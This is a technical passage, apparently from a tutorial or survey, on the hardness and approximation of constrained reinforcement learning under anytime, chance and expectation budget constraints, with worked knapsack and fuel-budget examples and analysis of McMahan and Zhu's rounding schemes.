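| Expectation, random policies allowed | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| One expectation constraint, deterministic policies | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Two expectation constraints, deterministic policies | NP-hard | NP-hard |
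| One chance constraint | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| One anytime constraint | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Two anytime constraints | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Where the difficulty lies

The knapsack problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. The exact method easily solves problems with whole-number weights and a limit of 1,000. If the weights and the limit have 30 digits, its table could need $10^{30}$ entries per step, even though the problem fits on a page. The Partition problem is also easy when its numbers are small.

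The episode must also be long for the problem to be hard. Ten items give only 1,024 selections to compare, however many digits the weights have, while 50 items give about $10^{15}$. Hard cases of the knapsack problem therefore combine many steps with finely graded costs. The hardness does not depend on the number of states, since both reductions use a single state.

A large number of constraints makes the problem hard even when every cost is 0 or 1. Suppose a host decides whether to invite each guest in turn, and some pairs of guests refuse to attend together. Each such pair has a budget of 1, and inviting either guest uses 1 of it. A feasible policy is a guest list without any of these pairs. Finding the longest such list is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu also conclude that no algorithm is likely to run in time polynomial in the number of constraints.

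### What random costs add

Nothing in the two reductions is random. With random costs, even working out the value of an obvious policy can be hard.

Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014), in *Expectations or Guarantees?*, give the example of a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes and wants the shortest average journey. The car takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than 60 in heavy traffic. The bicycle always arrives in time and takes 45 minutes on average. A better plan is to try the train first and, after three delays, go home and take the bicycle. This takes about 37.6 minutes on average and never more than 59. Minimizing the average time or guaranteeing the limit can each be done in polynomial time, but finding the shortest average journey within a guaranteed limit is NP-hard.

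The proof in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013) uses a series of random events to select some numbers from a list and add them to the cost. The agent then chooses between two options. One has a lower average cost, but its worst case stays within the limit only if the sum of the selected numbers is small enough. The best average cost therefore depends on how many of the possible selections have a small enough sum.

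Counting these selections is harder than finding one. If coin tosses decided which of the four knapsack items the agent carries, the total weight would be at most 10 in 10 of 16 cases. The Kth largest subset problem asks whether at least $K$ selections from a list have a sum of at most $B$. *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems* (Haase and Kiefer, 2015) proves that this problem is PP-complete. A problem is in PP if a polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2 exactly when "yes" is correct. PP includes all of NP, and Haase and Kiefer argue that the subset problem is probably not in NP. The commuter result comes from a reduction from this problem, so finding the best guaranteed journey is also PP-hard.

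*Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) shows that the same difficulty occurs even in models with no actions and no repeated states. In these models, it is PP-hard to decide whether the mean absolute deviation of a total reward, which is its average distance from its mean, reaches a given threshold.

The problem is even harder when it combines choice and chance. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study the problem of deciding whether some policy keeps the total cost within a limit with at least a given probability. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for models in which no state can occur twice before the end of the episode. A model with a fixed number of steps per episode meets this condition if the state includes the step number.

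In one of their examples, the first cost is 1 or 3 with equal chance. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal chance. The goal is a total cost of 5 or less. If the first cost is 1, the agent takes the certain cost, for a total of 4. If the first cost is 3, the certain cost would bring the total to 6, so the agent has to gamble. This policy succeeds with probability 3/4, while making the same choice in both cases succeeds with probability 1/2.

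Haase and Kiefer prove hardness using a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to add a number to a sum. One player wants the sum to reach an exact target. In their MDP, the agent takes this player's role and chance replaces the opponent. After each cost, the episode ends immediately with a small probability proportional to that cost. Ending this way counts as a success if the total is within the limit, so the agent does best to accumulate as much cost as it can without exceeding the limit.

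Their problem has a chance constraint, but adding a final step turns it into a problem with an anytime constraint. In the example with the gamble, the anytime budget is set to 9, the highest possible total, so no cost accumulated before the added step can exceed it. At the added step, the agent can claim a reward of 1 at a cost of 4 or decline at no cost. It can claim the reward only if its running cost is at most 5. The best value is therefore 3/4, the highest probability of finishing within the original limit.

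The same construction works in general, so finding the best value under a single anytime constraint is PSPACE-hard when costs are random. An algorithm can compute this value in polynomial space by exploring the possible futures one at a time and reusing memory. The yes-or-no version of the general problem is therefore PSPACE-complete, and it is in NP only if NP = PSPACE. McMahan and Zhu leave lower bounds on the exact complexity open, but the 2014 result already answers part of that question.

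With two budgets and random costs, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is PSPACE-hard. In the Partition model, suppose a coin toss decides which budget every second number counts against, while the agent decides for the rest. The agent must be able to use both budgets exactly, however the coin falls. This is the same game with an exact target, and chance again replaces the opponent.

The problem can be harder still when episodes have no fixed number of steps. Haase and Kiefer consider an agent that must gain at least a given amount of utility, with probability one, while keeping its total cost within a limit. Deciding whether this is possible is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it, even if P = NP.

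McMahan (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describes earlier results in constrained reinforcement learning as limited to random policies under expectation constraints. This description leaves out closely related work in formal verification. By 2014, Bruyère and colleagues had solved the problem of getting the best average performance under a strict limit on total cost by tracking the cost so far.

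### Hard problems and ordinary ones

These theorems are about the worst case, so they do not show that a typical problem is hard. They matter most for long episodes with finely graded costs or several budgets.

PP-hardness may also matter less in practice than it seems, because simulation can give a good estimate of a value even when computing it exactly may require counting an enormous number of outcomes. In the coin-toss version of the knapsack example, 10,000 simulated episodes would usually estimate the probability of 10/16 to within about 0.01. The agent might choose wrongly between two options of almost equal value, but it would lose little.

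A slow algorithm does not prove that a problem is hard. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a 15-step trial in which the budget was 15 and no single cost was above 1. Every policy was therefore feasible, and the best one was to take everything.

A better algorithm could skip many selections. In the four-item example, item 4 is lighter and more valuable than item 2, so the algorithm can skip item 2 alone. Of the ten selections that fit, it needs to consider only three: nothing, item 4, and items 2 and 4 together. Each of the other seven has an alternative that is at least as light and at least as valuable. This shortcut works when the agent chooses between the selections, but if chance decides the costs, the agent also needs a plan for the unlucky outcomes.

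McMahan and Zhu suggest that worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic, and propose two alternatives without carrying them out. Average-case analysis measures how long an algorithm takes on randomly generated problems. Smoothed analysis takes any problem, including the worst one, and adds a little random noise to its numbers. If the problem is then usually easy, the hard cases depend on precise coincidences that are unlikely in practice. The noise would not by itself speed up the exact method, because sums that were equal would now differ slightly, and the method would have to track more running costs.

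## Approximation by letting the budget slip slightly

The exact method is slow when costs can add up to a huge number of different totals. McMahan and Zhu reduce that number by rounding every cost down to a multiple of a fixed unit. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to a small amount that the user sets in advance.

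There are two ways to set this amount. For a positive number $\varepsilon$, a policy is $\varepsilon$-additive feasible if

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\left[C_k \le B + \varepsilon \text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,H\right] = 1 .$$

It is $\varepsilon$-relative feasible if the same holds with $B(1+\varepsilon)$ in place of $B + \varepsilon$, for a positive budget. With a budget of 10 units of fuel, a relative error of 0.05 allows 10.5 units. If the budget is 0, the relative version allows no excess, so only the additive version is useful.

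Both definitions limit the size of an overrun but not how often it happens, so a policy may exceed $B$ in every episode as long as it never exceeds the higher limit. A chance constraint limits how often overruns happen but not how large they are.

### Counting costs in coarse units

The scheme uses a unit $\ell$, which is $\varepsilon/H$ for the additive version and $\varepsilon B/H$ for the relative version. The agent keeps a rounded running cost $\hat C_k$, which starts at $\hat C_0 = 0$ and changes at each step by

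$$\hat C_k = \hat C_{k-1} + \ell \left\lfloor \frac{c_k}{\ell} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ is the largest whole number that is not above $x$. With a unit of 3, a cost of 8 counts as 6 and a cost of 2 counts as 0.

The rest of the method is the same as the exact one, but uses the rounded running cost instead of the true one. An action is admissible if the rounded running cost stays at or below $B$ for every cost the action might incur. To follow the policy, the agent rounds each cost as it occurs and uses the rounded total to look up its next action.

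Rounding also removes the exact method's requirement that each action have finitely many possible costs. If driving a stretch of road can use any amount of fuel between 4 and 8 units, and costs are rounded down to whole units, the rounded cost is 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. The probability that the rounded cost is 5 is the probability of using at least 5 but less than 6 units.

Negative costs require one more rule, because repeated refunds could give the running cost a very large number of possible values. Let $c_{\max}$ be the largest possible cost of a single step. If the running cost is at most $B - (H-k)\,c_{\max}$ after step $k$, the agent can do anything in the remaining steps without exceeding the budget. With $B = 10$, $c_{\max} = 8$ and two steps left, this threshold is −6, so running costs of −7 and −1,000 can be treated the same. McMahan and Zhu replace every value below the threshold with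 the threshold, rounded down to a multiple of $\ell$.

### Why the overrun is at most ε

Rounding a cost down to a multiple of $\ell$ removes less than $\ell$:

$$c_k - \ell \;<\; \ell\left\lfloor \frac{c_k}{\ell} \right\rfloor \;\le\; c_k .$$

This also holds for negative costs. With a unit of 4, a refund of 6 counts as a refund of 8, so the rounded cost is again too low by less than one unit.

Adding the inequality over the first $k$ steps gives

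$$C_k - k\ell \;<\; \hat C_k \;\le\; C_k .$$

The policy keeps $\hat C_k$ at or below $B$, so the true running cost satisfies $C_k < B + k\ell \le B + H\ell$. This limit is $B + \varepsilon$ in the additive version, where $H\ell = \varepsilon$, and $B(1+\varepsilon)$ in the relative version, where $H\ell = \varepsilon B$. The threshold rule for negative costs does not affect the result because it applies only when the agent can no longer exceed the budget.

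### Why rounding down loses no value

Since $\hat C_k \le C_k$, any policy that keeps the true running cost within $B$ also keeps the rounded one within $B$. Every policy that is feasible in the original problem is therefore feasible in the rounded problem, where it earns the same rewards. So the best value in the rounded problem is at least $V^*(B)$, the best value in the original.

The policy's value is also at most $V^*(B+\varepsilon)$, because the policy is feasible for a budget of $B + \varepsilon$. It may fall short of this bound. The extra room comes from rounding errors, which may not allow the best policy for the larger budget if they are too small or affect the wrong actions.

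By the same argument, if the scheme finds no policy within the rounded budget, the original problem has no feasible policy. If the scheme does find one, the original problem may still have no feasible policy. For example, the list 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 has no equal split, so no policy is feasible with two budgets of 8. With $\varepsilon = 4.8$ and six steps, the unit is 0.8 and each 3 counts as 2.4, so the scheme accepts a split into 9 and 7, or into 10 and 6.

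A guarantee of full value that lets the cost slightly exceed the limit is called bicriteria. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mcmahan, 2025) extends this guarantee to a broad class of constraints, including chance constraints.

### Rounding on the two-leg trip

The trip has two steps, so the unit is half of $\varepsilon$. The rounded fuel consumption for two choices of $\varepsilon$ is as follows.

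| Leg | Speed | Fuel used | Counted with $\varepsilon = 6$, $\ell = 3$ | Counted with $\varepsilon = 4$, $\ell = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 4 or 8 | 3 or 6 | 4 or 8 |
| 1 | Slow | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Fast | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | Slow | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With $\varepsilon = 6$, going fast on both legs has a rounded total of at most $6 + 3 = 9$, which is within 10. The scheme therefore returns this policy, which has a value of 11, compared with 8.5 for the exact solution. The true running cost reaches 13 in half of all episodes, which is within the permitted 16, but a vehicle with only 10 units of fuel would run out.

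With $\varepsilon = 4$, a fast first leg that uses 8 units counts as 8, and going fast again would bring the rounded total to 12. So the vehicle must go slow after such a leg, and the scheme returns the exact solution, which has a value of 8.5. The scheme does not find the option of going fast on both legs, although it is 4-additive feasible because 13 is below 14.

A larger $\varepsilon$ doesn't always lead to a larger overrun. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the unit is 4, and the two possible costs of a fast first leg are both multiples of 4, so the scheme again returns the exact solution.

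The planner tends to exploit the rounding, because costs just below a multiple of the unit are rounded down the most. With a unit of 3, the costs of 8 and 5 each lose 2 units, and the scheme chooses the policy that combines them. A check that adds the true cost of the next action to the rounded cost of the past ones reduces this effect without extra computation. After a first leg of 8 units, the fast second leg would then bring the total to $6 + 5 = 11$, so the vehicle would go slow. This check still admits every policy feasible in the original problem, and it reduces the largest possible overrun from $H\ell$ to $(H-1)\ell$.

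A single forward pass can also compute how far a finished policy exceeds the budget. It finds the highest true running cost with which the policy can reach each pair of state and rounded cost. If none of these costs exceeds $B$, the policy is feasible in the original problem. It is then also optimal, because its value is at least the best feasible value. For $\varepsilon = 4$ the highest cost is 10, which proves that the policy is optimal without running the exact method.

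### Running time

The running time depends on how many values the rounded running cost can take. The threshold rule keeps these values between about $B - Hc_{\max}$ and $B$, a range that contains at most $Hc_{\max}/\ell + 2$ multiples of the unit $\ell$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bounds for a single budget are as follows.

| Version | Number of rounded running costs | Time, of order |
|---|---|---|
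| Additive | $H^2 c_{\max}/\varepsilon + 2$ | $H^5 S^2 A\, c_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Relative, if $c_{\max} \le \lvert B\rvert$ | $H^2/\varepsilon + 2$ | $H^5 S^2 A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Relative, if no cost is negative | $H/\varepsilon + 1$ | $H^3 S^2 A/\varepsilon^2$ |

The last row has a smaller count because the rounded running cost can only take the values $0, \ell, 2\ell, \dots$ up to $B$, and $B/\ell = H/\varepsilon$. With 50 steps, a relative error of 0.1 and no negative costs, it has at most 501 possible values, however many digits the costs have. With 100 states, 4 actions and two possible costs per action, the computation takes about two billion operations. The bound in the table is much higher, $5 \times 10^{11}$, because it allows for actions with hundreds of different rounded costs.

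The bound on the number of episodes needed to learn from experience also shrinks, because the smaller count replaces the cost diversity $D$. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* uses a similar grid for its own problem. It represents the possible remaining budgets, from $-H$ to $H$, with $2H/\varepsilon$ points and keeps the same order of sample complexity.

With $d$ budgets, the counts in the table are raised to the power $d$. The 501 values for one budget in the example become about 251,000 combinations for two budgets and 126 million for three. The scheme runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of budgets, but the time grows exponentially with that number.

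The scheme does not find exact solutions quickly. If all costs and the budget are whole numbers, any overrun is also a whole number, so an additive error below 1 gives an exact solution. But this means a relative error below $1/B$, which requires more than $HB$ rounded running costs. For a budget with 30 digits, that is no better than the exact method.

### Why single costs must not be too large

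The additive version takes polynomial time if $c_{\max}$ is at most polynomial in the input size. A cost of $10^{30}$ takes only 31 digits to write in the input, but with 50 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$ it produces more than $10^{33}$ multiples of the unit. The relative version can handle such costs if the budget is comparably large. McMahan and Zhu require $c_{\max} \le |B|$ and note that a polynomial multiple of $|B|$ is also enough. If a single cost could be 100 times the budget, the number of rounded running costs would be about 100 times higher.

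For a vehicle, the condition means that no stretch of road uses more than a full tank. It holds automatically when no cost is negative, because the algorithm can delete any action that could exceed the budget by itself. With negative costs, such an action can be useful. For example, a firm with a credit line of 10 could receive an advance of 1,000 and then spend 1,005, ending with a running cost of 5.

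Proposition 4 in McMahan and Zhu's paper shows that some such condition is necessary. Without one, finding a policy that has at least the best value and exceeds the budget by no more than the permitted error is NP-hard for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

The additive case follows from the ordinary knapsack problem. All weights and the weight limit are whole numbers, so any overrun is at least 1. An algorithm that may exceed the limit by at most $\varepsilon < 1$ therefore cannot overfill the knapsack, and it would solve the problem exactly. For a larger $\varepsilon$, one can multiply all weights and the weight limit by a whole number greater than $\varepsilon$. Any overrun would then be larger than $\varepsilon$, so the same argument applies.

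An example for the relative case has a budget of 1 and a large refund at the start. It uses the Partition problem with the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 10. The agent may first take an item with value 0 and weight −10. For each number $x$ in turn, it then decides whether to take an item whose value and weight are both $2x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the running cost may reach 1.5.

To get a value of at least 10, the agent must take numbers that sum to at least 5 and whose weights sum to at least 10. It can do this only if it takes the refund first. The running cost then ends at exactly 0 if the numbers sum to 5, but at 2 if they sum to 6, which is above 1.5. The running cost never falls after the refund, so only the final step matters. A value of 10 is therefore possible exactly when some of the numbers on the list sum to half the total.

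The same argument applies to any list of positive whole numbers with an even sum $T$, a refund of $T$ and a target value of $T$. An algorithm that guarantees the best value while exceeding the budget by a relative error below 1 would decide whether an equal split exists. Multiplying the weights, but not the budget, by a large enough constant extends the result to larger errors. In the hard cases of the Partition problem, where the numbers have many digits, individual costs are far larger than the budget of 1.

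The published proof gives the refund a value of $-T$ and sets the target at 0. An agent that takes nothing then has a value and a cost of 0, so it reaches the target whether or not an equal split exists. Setting the refund's value to 0 and the target to $T$, as above, repairs the proof.

### Discounted costs without an end

McMahan and Zhu extend the approximation to discounted problems with an infinite horizon, which the exact method cannot solve in general. They cut off the episode at a point where all later costs together are negligible. If each cost is at most $c_{\max}$ and the discount factor is $\beta$, the costs after the first $H$ steps add up to at most

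$$\frac{\beta^H c_{\max}}{1-\beta} .$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.9$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and the permitted overrun is 1. The costs after step 29 add up to at most 0.47, which fits within half of the overrun, so the agent only needs to plan for 29 steps. The other half can cover the rounding, which allows a unit of $0.5/29$, or about 0.017.

The cut-off can also reduce the value, because the plan ignores rewards that come later. If each reward is between 0 and 10 and the loss must be at most 0.1, the agent has to plan for 66 steps. This version guarantees a value as close to the best as the user wants, whereas the version for finite episodes guarantees the best value itself.

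### A strict variant that never overspends

If an overrun is unacceptable, the scheme can run with budget $B - \varepsilon$ instead of $B$. The true running cost then never exceeds $(B - \varepsilon) + \varepsilon = B$, so the policy satisfies the original anytime constraint. In the relative version, the smaller budget is $B/(1+\varepsilon)$.

The relative version must also calculate its unit from the smaller budget. With $B = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the smaller budget is 6.25 and the unit for two steps is $0.6 \times 6.25/2 = 1.875$. With the full budget's unit of 3, the guarantee would only limit the running cost to $6.25 + 6 = 12.25$.

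The strict variant gives up the guarantee on value. On the two-leg trip with an additive error of 6, it plans with a budget of 4 and a unit of 3. A fast first leg can count as 6, which exceeds this budget, and a fast second leg after a slow first leg, which counts as 3, would also bring the total to 6. The only policy left is to go slow on both legs, for a value of 3 instead of 8.5. The relative version with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ reserves only 3.75 units and returns the policy of going slow and then fast, for a value of 8.

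How much is lost depends on the jumps in the best value as the budget grows. The strict variant earns at least $V^*(B - \varepsilon)$, because the scheme always achieves the best value for the budget it plans with. It cannot earn more than $V^*(B)$, because its policy is feasible. The loss is therefore at most

$$V^*(B) - V^*(B - \varepsilon) ,$$

which is the total height of the jumps above $B - \varepsilon$ and up to $B$. On the trip, the best value jumps at 5, 8, 10 and 13 units. A vehicle with 12 units loses nothing if $\varepsilon$ is 2 or less. A vehicle with 10 units loses at least 0.5 however small $\varepsilon$ is. The best policy can use exactly 10 units, and rounding removes less than $\varepsilon$ from that total, so it always remains above $10 - \varepsilon$.

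The loss is small when the agent makes many small purchases that it can decline for free. Suppose it has a budget of 100 and chooses from a long list of offers, each with a fixed cost of at most 1. To reduce its spending to 95, it can drop offers from the best selection, starting with those that earn the least reward per unit of cost. The dropped offers cost less than 6 in total, so it loses at most 6% of the reward. McMahan and Zhu conjecture that the strict variant also does well when costs are random but well concentrated, and test it on uniformly distributed costs.

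In the worst case, the strict variant finds no policy. A vehicle with 5 units can complete the trip by going slow on both legs, which uses all 5. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the strict variant plans with only 3 units and finds no way to complete the trip. If there is a single budget, the agent can then fall back on the policy that needs the least of it, but with two or more budgets there may be no such fallback.

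Rounding costs up is a better way to avoid overspending when no cost is negative. If every cost is rounded up to a multiple of $\ell$ and the budget stays at $B$, the true running cost never exceeds the rounded one, so the policy is again feasible. Each cost rounded up is at most $\ell$ more than the same cost rounded down. A policy that keeps its rounded-down total within $B - H\ell$ therefore keeps its rounded-up total within $B$, so this method never does worse than the strict variant with the same unit. On the trip with a unit of 3, the slow first leg counts as 3 and the fast second leg as 6. Their total of 9 is within 10, and the vehicle earns 8 instead of 3. The method still misses the best policy, because a first leg that uses 8 units counts as 9 and a slow second leg counts as 3, for a total of 12.

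## Approximation by giving up a little reward

Rounding costs up keeps an agent within its budget but puts no limit on how much reward it may lose. For a single anytime budget, McMahan's 2024 paper on deterministic policies gives a polynomial-time scheme for finding a policy that never exceeds the budget and has a value within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best. The scheme rounds rewards and leaves costs exact.

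### From the most reward to the least cost

The original problem is to find the highest value achievable within a budget. McMahan instead looks for the lowest peak cost at which the agent can achieve a given value. A policy's peak cost is the highest running cost it can reach at any step, so a policy satisfies the anytime constraint exactly when its peak cost is at most $B$.

| Value to secure on the two-leg trip | Least peak cost | Policy |
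|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 5 | Slow on both legs |
| Above 3, up to 8 | 8 | Slow, then fast |
| Above 8, up to 8.5 | 10 | Fast, then fast or slow depending on the fuel used |
| Above 8.5, up to 11 | 13 | Fast on both legs |
| Above 11 | Impossible | None |

With 10 units of fuel, the answer to the original problem is 8.5, the highest value whose least peak is at most 10.

We can always find the best policy within the budget by minimizing peak cost instead. Let $V^*$ be the best value within the budget. Some policy achieves $V^*$ with a peak of at most $B$, so the least peak for $V^*$ is also at most $B$. Any policy that secures $V^*$ at the least peak is therefore feasible and optimal. The agent doesn't know $V^*$ in advance, but it can compute the least peak for every possible value and pick the highest value whose least peak is at most $B$.

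### Value demands

While the exact method records how much the agent has spent, McMahan's scheme records how much reward the agent still has to earn on average, which he calls its value demand. The augmented state is a pair $(s, v)$ of an ordinary state and a demand.

When the agent takes an action, it also sets a new demand for each outcome that could follow. These demands may differ, but together with the immediate reward they must cover the current demand on average. If the action earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s')$, the condition is

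$$r + \sum_{s'} P(s')\, v_{s'} \ge v .$$

On the two-leg trip, the vehicle starts with a demand of 8.5. A fast first leg earns 5, which leaves an average of 3.5 to earn on the second. The demand for the second leg can then be 6 if the first leg used 4 units of fuel and 1 if it used 8, because $\tfrac12 \cdot 6 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 3.5$. A demand of 6 requires going fast, which uses 5 units, and a demand of 1 allows going slow, which uses 2. Total fuel use is $4 + 5 = 9$ or $8 + 2 = 10$, so the peak is 10.

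Other splits have a higher peak cost. If the demand were 3.5 in both cases, the vehicle would always have to go fast on the second leg, since going slow earns only 1, and the peak cost would be 13. A slow first leg cannot meet the demand, because it earns 2 and leaves 6.5, which is more than the second leg can provide.

Let $m_h(s,v)$ be the least peak cost, counted from step $h$ onwards, at which an agent in state $s$ can meet a demand of $v$. After the last step it is 0 if $v \le 0$ and infinite otherwise, because the agent can earn nothing more. For earlier steps,

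$$m_h(s,v) = \min_{a,\ \text{demands}}\ \max_{(c,s')\ \text{possible}} \Big[\, c + \max\big(0,\ m_{h+1}(s', v_{c,s'})\big) \Big],$$

where the minimum covers all actions and all demands that satisfy the condition above. If the demand is so low that every policy meets it, this is the recursion for the minimum budget. McMahan's scheme thus extends the minimum budget from one number per state to one number for each state and demand.

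The formula lets the demand depend on the cost $c$ as well as on the next state, as the trip requires. McMahan's main text assumes fixed costs. An appendix extends the scheme to random costs, but its formula still adds a single cost outside the maximum, which gives the wrong peak. If that cost were the highest possible one, the appendix formula would combine a first leg of 8 units with the fast second leg that follows a first leg of 4, for a peak of 13. Adding each cost to the later peak that follows it gives the correct peak of 10.

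To follow the finished policy, the agent needs to remember only its current demand. But the exact version of the method, though correct, is slow because the number of possible demands can be enormous. Almost every policy may have a different value. With two states, two actions and five steps, McMahan's bound on the number of values from one starting state is $2^{31}$, or about two billion.

### Costs that can be computed recursively

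McMahan proves his result for a class of cost measures that he calls time-space recursive. In this class, the cost of a policy from any step onwards equals the immediate cost plus a function $f$ of the probabilities of the next states and the later costs from each of them. $f$ must never fall when a later cost rises, so the agent can minimise the later cost in each next state separately. It must also be infinite if any later cost is infinite, which excludes actions that lead to a demand the agent cannot meet.

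That is the recursion over time. The recursion over states requires that one can compute $f$ by going through the next states one at a time:

$$g_t = \alpha\big(\beta(P(t),\, C(t)),\ g_{t+1}\big), \qquad g_{S+1} = 0 .$$

Here $C(t)$ is the cost from the next state $t$ onward, $\beta$ adjusts that cost for the probability of reaching $t$, and $\alpha$ combines the adjusted cost with the result so far. The final result, $g_1$, is the value of $f$.

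| Constraint | Adjusting for probability ($\beta$) | Combining ($\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Multiply the cost by the probability | Add |
| Episode-end | Ignore states with probability zero | Take the larger |
| Anytime | Ignore states with probability zero | Take the larger, but at least 0 |

An anytime cost meets the condition because the peak is $c + \max(0, \text{highest later peak})$, as in the recursion for the minimum budget. If three next states are possible, with later peaks of 2, 5 and −6, the running maximum starts at 0, rises to 2 and then 5, and stays at 5. An action with cost $c = 3$ then has a peak of 8.

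A chance constraint does not fit this form. Whether an episode counts as a breach depends on its total cost since the start, so one cannot compute the probability of a breach from the later steps alone. McMahan also notes that approximation is provably hard for chance constraints.

The class is this general because of expectation constraints. When a policy must be deterministic and keep its average cost within a limit, how much cost the agent can incur after one outcome depends on what it would have done after another. Setting the demands in advance removes this dependence, so the agent can plan for each next state separately. McMahan's scheme was the first polynomial-time approximation for this problem, almost 25 years after Feinberg proved it NP-hard.

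### Why splitting a demand can be a knapsack problem

Even when each state has only a few possible demands, the number of ways to split a demand can be huge. For example, fifty next states with two possible demands each allow $2^{50}$ combinations.

Under an expectation constraint, finding the best combination is a knapsack problem. Suppose the next state is one of four places, each with probability 1/4. Each place offers one item from the earlier knapsack example. The agent can accept the item, which adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, or decline it.

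| Place | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 |
| 4 | 50 | 3 |

To earn 22.5 on average, the agent must plan to accept items worth at least 90 in total. The lowest expected cost is a quarter of the smallest total weight that reaches this value. Items 2 and 4 reach it with a total weight of 7, so the lowest expected cost is 1.75. Finding the lightest selection with a given value is as hard as finding the most valuable selection with a given weight.

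McMahan's algorithm approximates the split by going through the next states in order, choosing a demand for each, and tracking the average value secured so far. If two choices for the earlier states secure the same value, the algorithm needs to keep only the one with the lower cost. To limit how many different values it must track, it rounds the value secured so far down to a grid after every state. This is a second use of dynamic programming, inside each step of the usual backward pass through the episode.

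An anytime constraint makes the split much easier. The agent ends up in only one of the four places, so its peak cost is the weight of the heaviest item it plans to accept, not a sum of weights. It can go through the items from lightest to heaviest. Item 4 weighs 3 and is worth 50, and adding item 2, which weighs 4, brings the total value to 90, so the least peak is 4.

The same procedure works for any action. It starts with a low limit on the peak cost, gives each outcome the largest demand the agent can meet within that limit, and raises the limit until the average is high enough. If the vehicle takes a fast first leg on the trip, a limit of 9 leaves 5 units of fuel if the leg used 4, but only 1 if it used 8, which is not enough to finish. A limit of 10 leaves 6 or 2 units, enough for demands of 6 and 1, which are exactly what the vehicle needs. McMahan's statement that a single update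 can be as hard as the knapsack problem is therefore true of the class as a whole, but not of anytime constraints.

### How rounding errors add up

McMahan's scheme keeps only demands that are multiples of a unit $\delta$. It rounds both from one step to the next and from one next state to another within a step, and it loses some value each time.

Rounding the demands for the next states reduces their average by at most $\delta$, however many states there are, because the probabilities add up to 1. Rounding the partial value after each of $S$ states can lose another $S\delta$. The scheme accepts a split that falls short by up to $(S+1)\delta$, so that it does not reject a good split because of rounding. Over $H$ steps, the shortfall is at most $H(S+1)\delta$, and rounding the initial demand can add one more $\delta$. McMahan therefore sets

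$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

which makes the total loss at most $\varepsilon$.

### The two guarantees

Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest absolute value of any reward. Theorem 2 in McMahan's paper states that the scheme either correctly reports that no policy is feasible or returns a feasible policy with a value of at least $V^* - \varepsilon$, in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}\right).$$

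The exponents come from the size of the grid. Values range from $-Hr_{\max}$ to $Hr_{\max}$, so the grid has on the order of $H^2 S r_{\max}/\varepsilon$ possible demands. For each step, state, action and next state, the algorithm tries every combination of a current demand, a demand for the next state and a partial value. The running time is therefore proportional to $HS^2A$ times the cube of the grid size.

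If no reward is negative, the scheme can guarantee a fraction of the best value instead. Theorem 3 promises a value of at least $(1-\varepsilon)V^*$ in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^7 S^5 A}{\varepsilon^3}\,\log^3\frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}\,p_{\min}}\right),$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $p_{\min}$ have to be the smallest positive reward and the smallest positive transition probability for the formula to make sense. The grid is now geometric, with each demand larger than the one before by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, about 1,375 demands cover the range from 1 to 1,000,000, whereas an even grid with a spacing of 1 would need a million. This matters when rewards differ greatly in size, or when the best value is far smaller than the largest reward.

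Both theorems need their assumptions about rewards. An additive guarantee is possible in polynomial time only if $r_{\max}$ is not too large, because in a knapsack problem with whole-number values, a solution that loses less than 1 is optimal. An additive overrun needs a limit on costs for the same reason.

When rewards can be negative, a relative guarantee may not allow any loss of reward. If the agent in the four-item knapsack example received a reward of −90 at the start, its best value would be 0. Any percentage of 0 is 0, so only an exactly optimal policy would meet the guarantee.

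### Whether such a running time is usable

For the earlier model with 50 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted loss of 1, the bound in Theorem 2 is about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which would take about a million years at a billion operations per second. With 10 steps, 5 states and 2 actions, it would take about a minute at the same speed. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 128, doubling the number of states multiplies it by 32, and halving the permitted loss multiplies it by 8. McMahan reports no trials, and so no measured running times to compare with these bounds.

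An appendix to the paper contains a faster version. The original algorithm adds up the value secured so far and compares it with the demand at the end, so it needs a separate calculation for every demand. The faster version starts from the demand and subtracts what each next state will provide, then checks whether the immediate reward covers the rest. That final check no longer depends on the initial demand, so a single calculation serves all demands. The time for the additive guarantee falls to

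$$O\!\left(\frac{H^5 S^4 A\, r_{\max}^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

which is about four years for the larger model.

These bounds assume that every action can lead to every state. If each action had at most two possible next states, the algorithm could skip the others, and rounding errors would build up over two states instead of 100. The factor $S^4$ would then shrink from 100 million to about 800, and the running time from four years to about 17 minutes. Many physical models have only a few next states per action. For example, a vehicle at one junction can reach only a few others on its next move. Random costs raise the bounds, because the agent has to set a demand for every combination of cost and next state.

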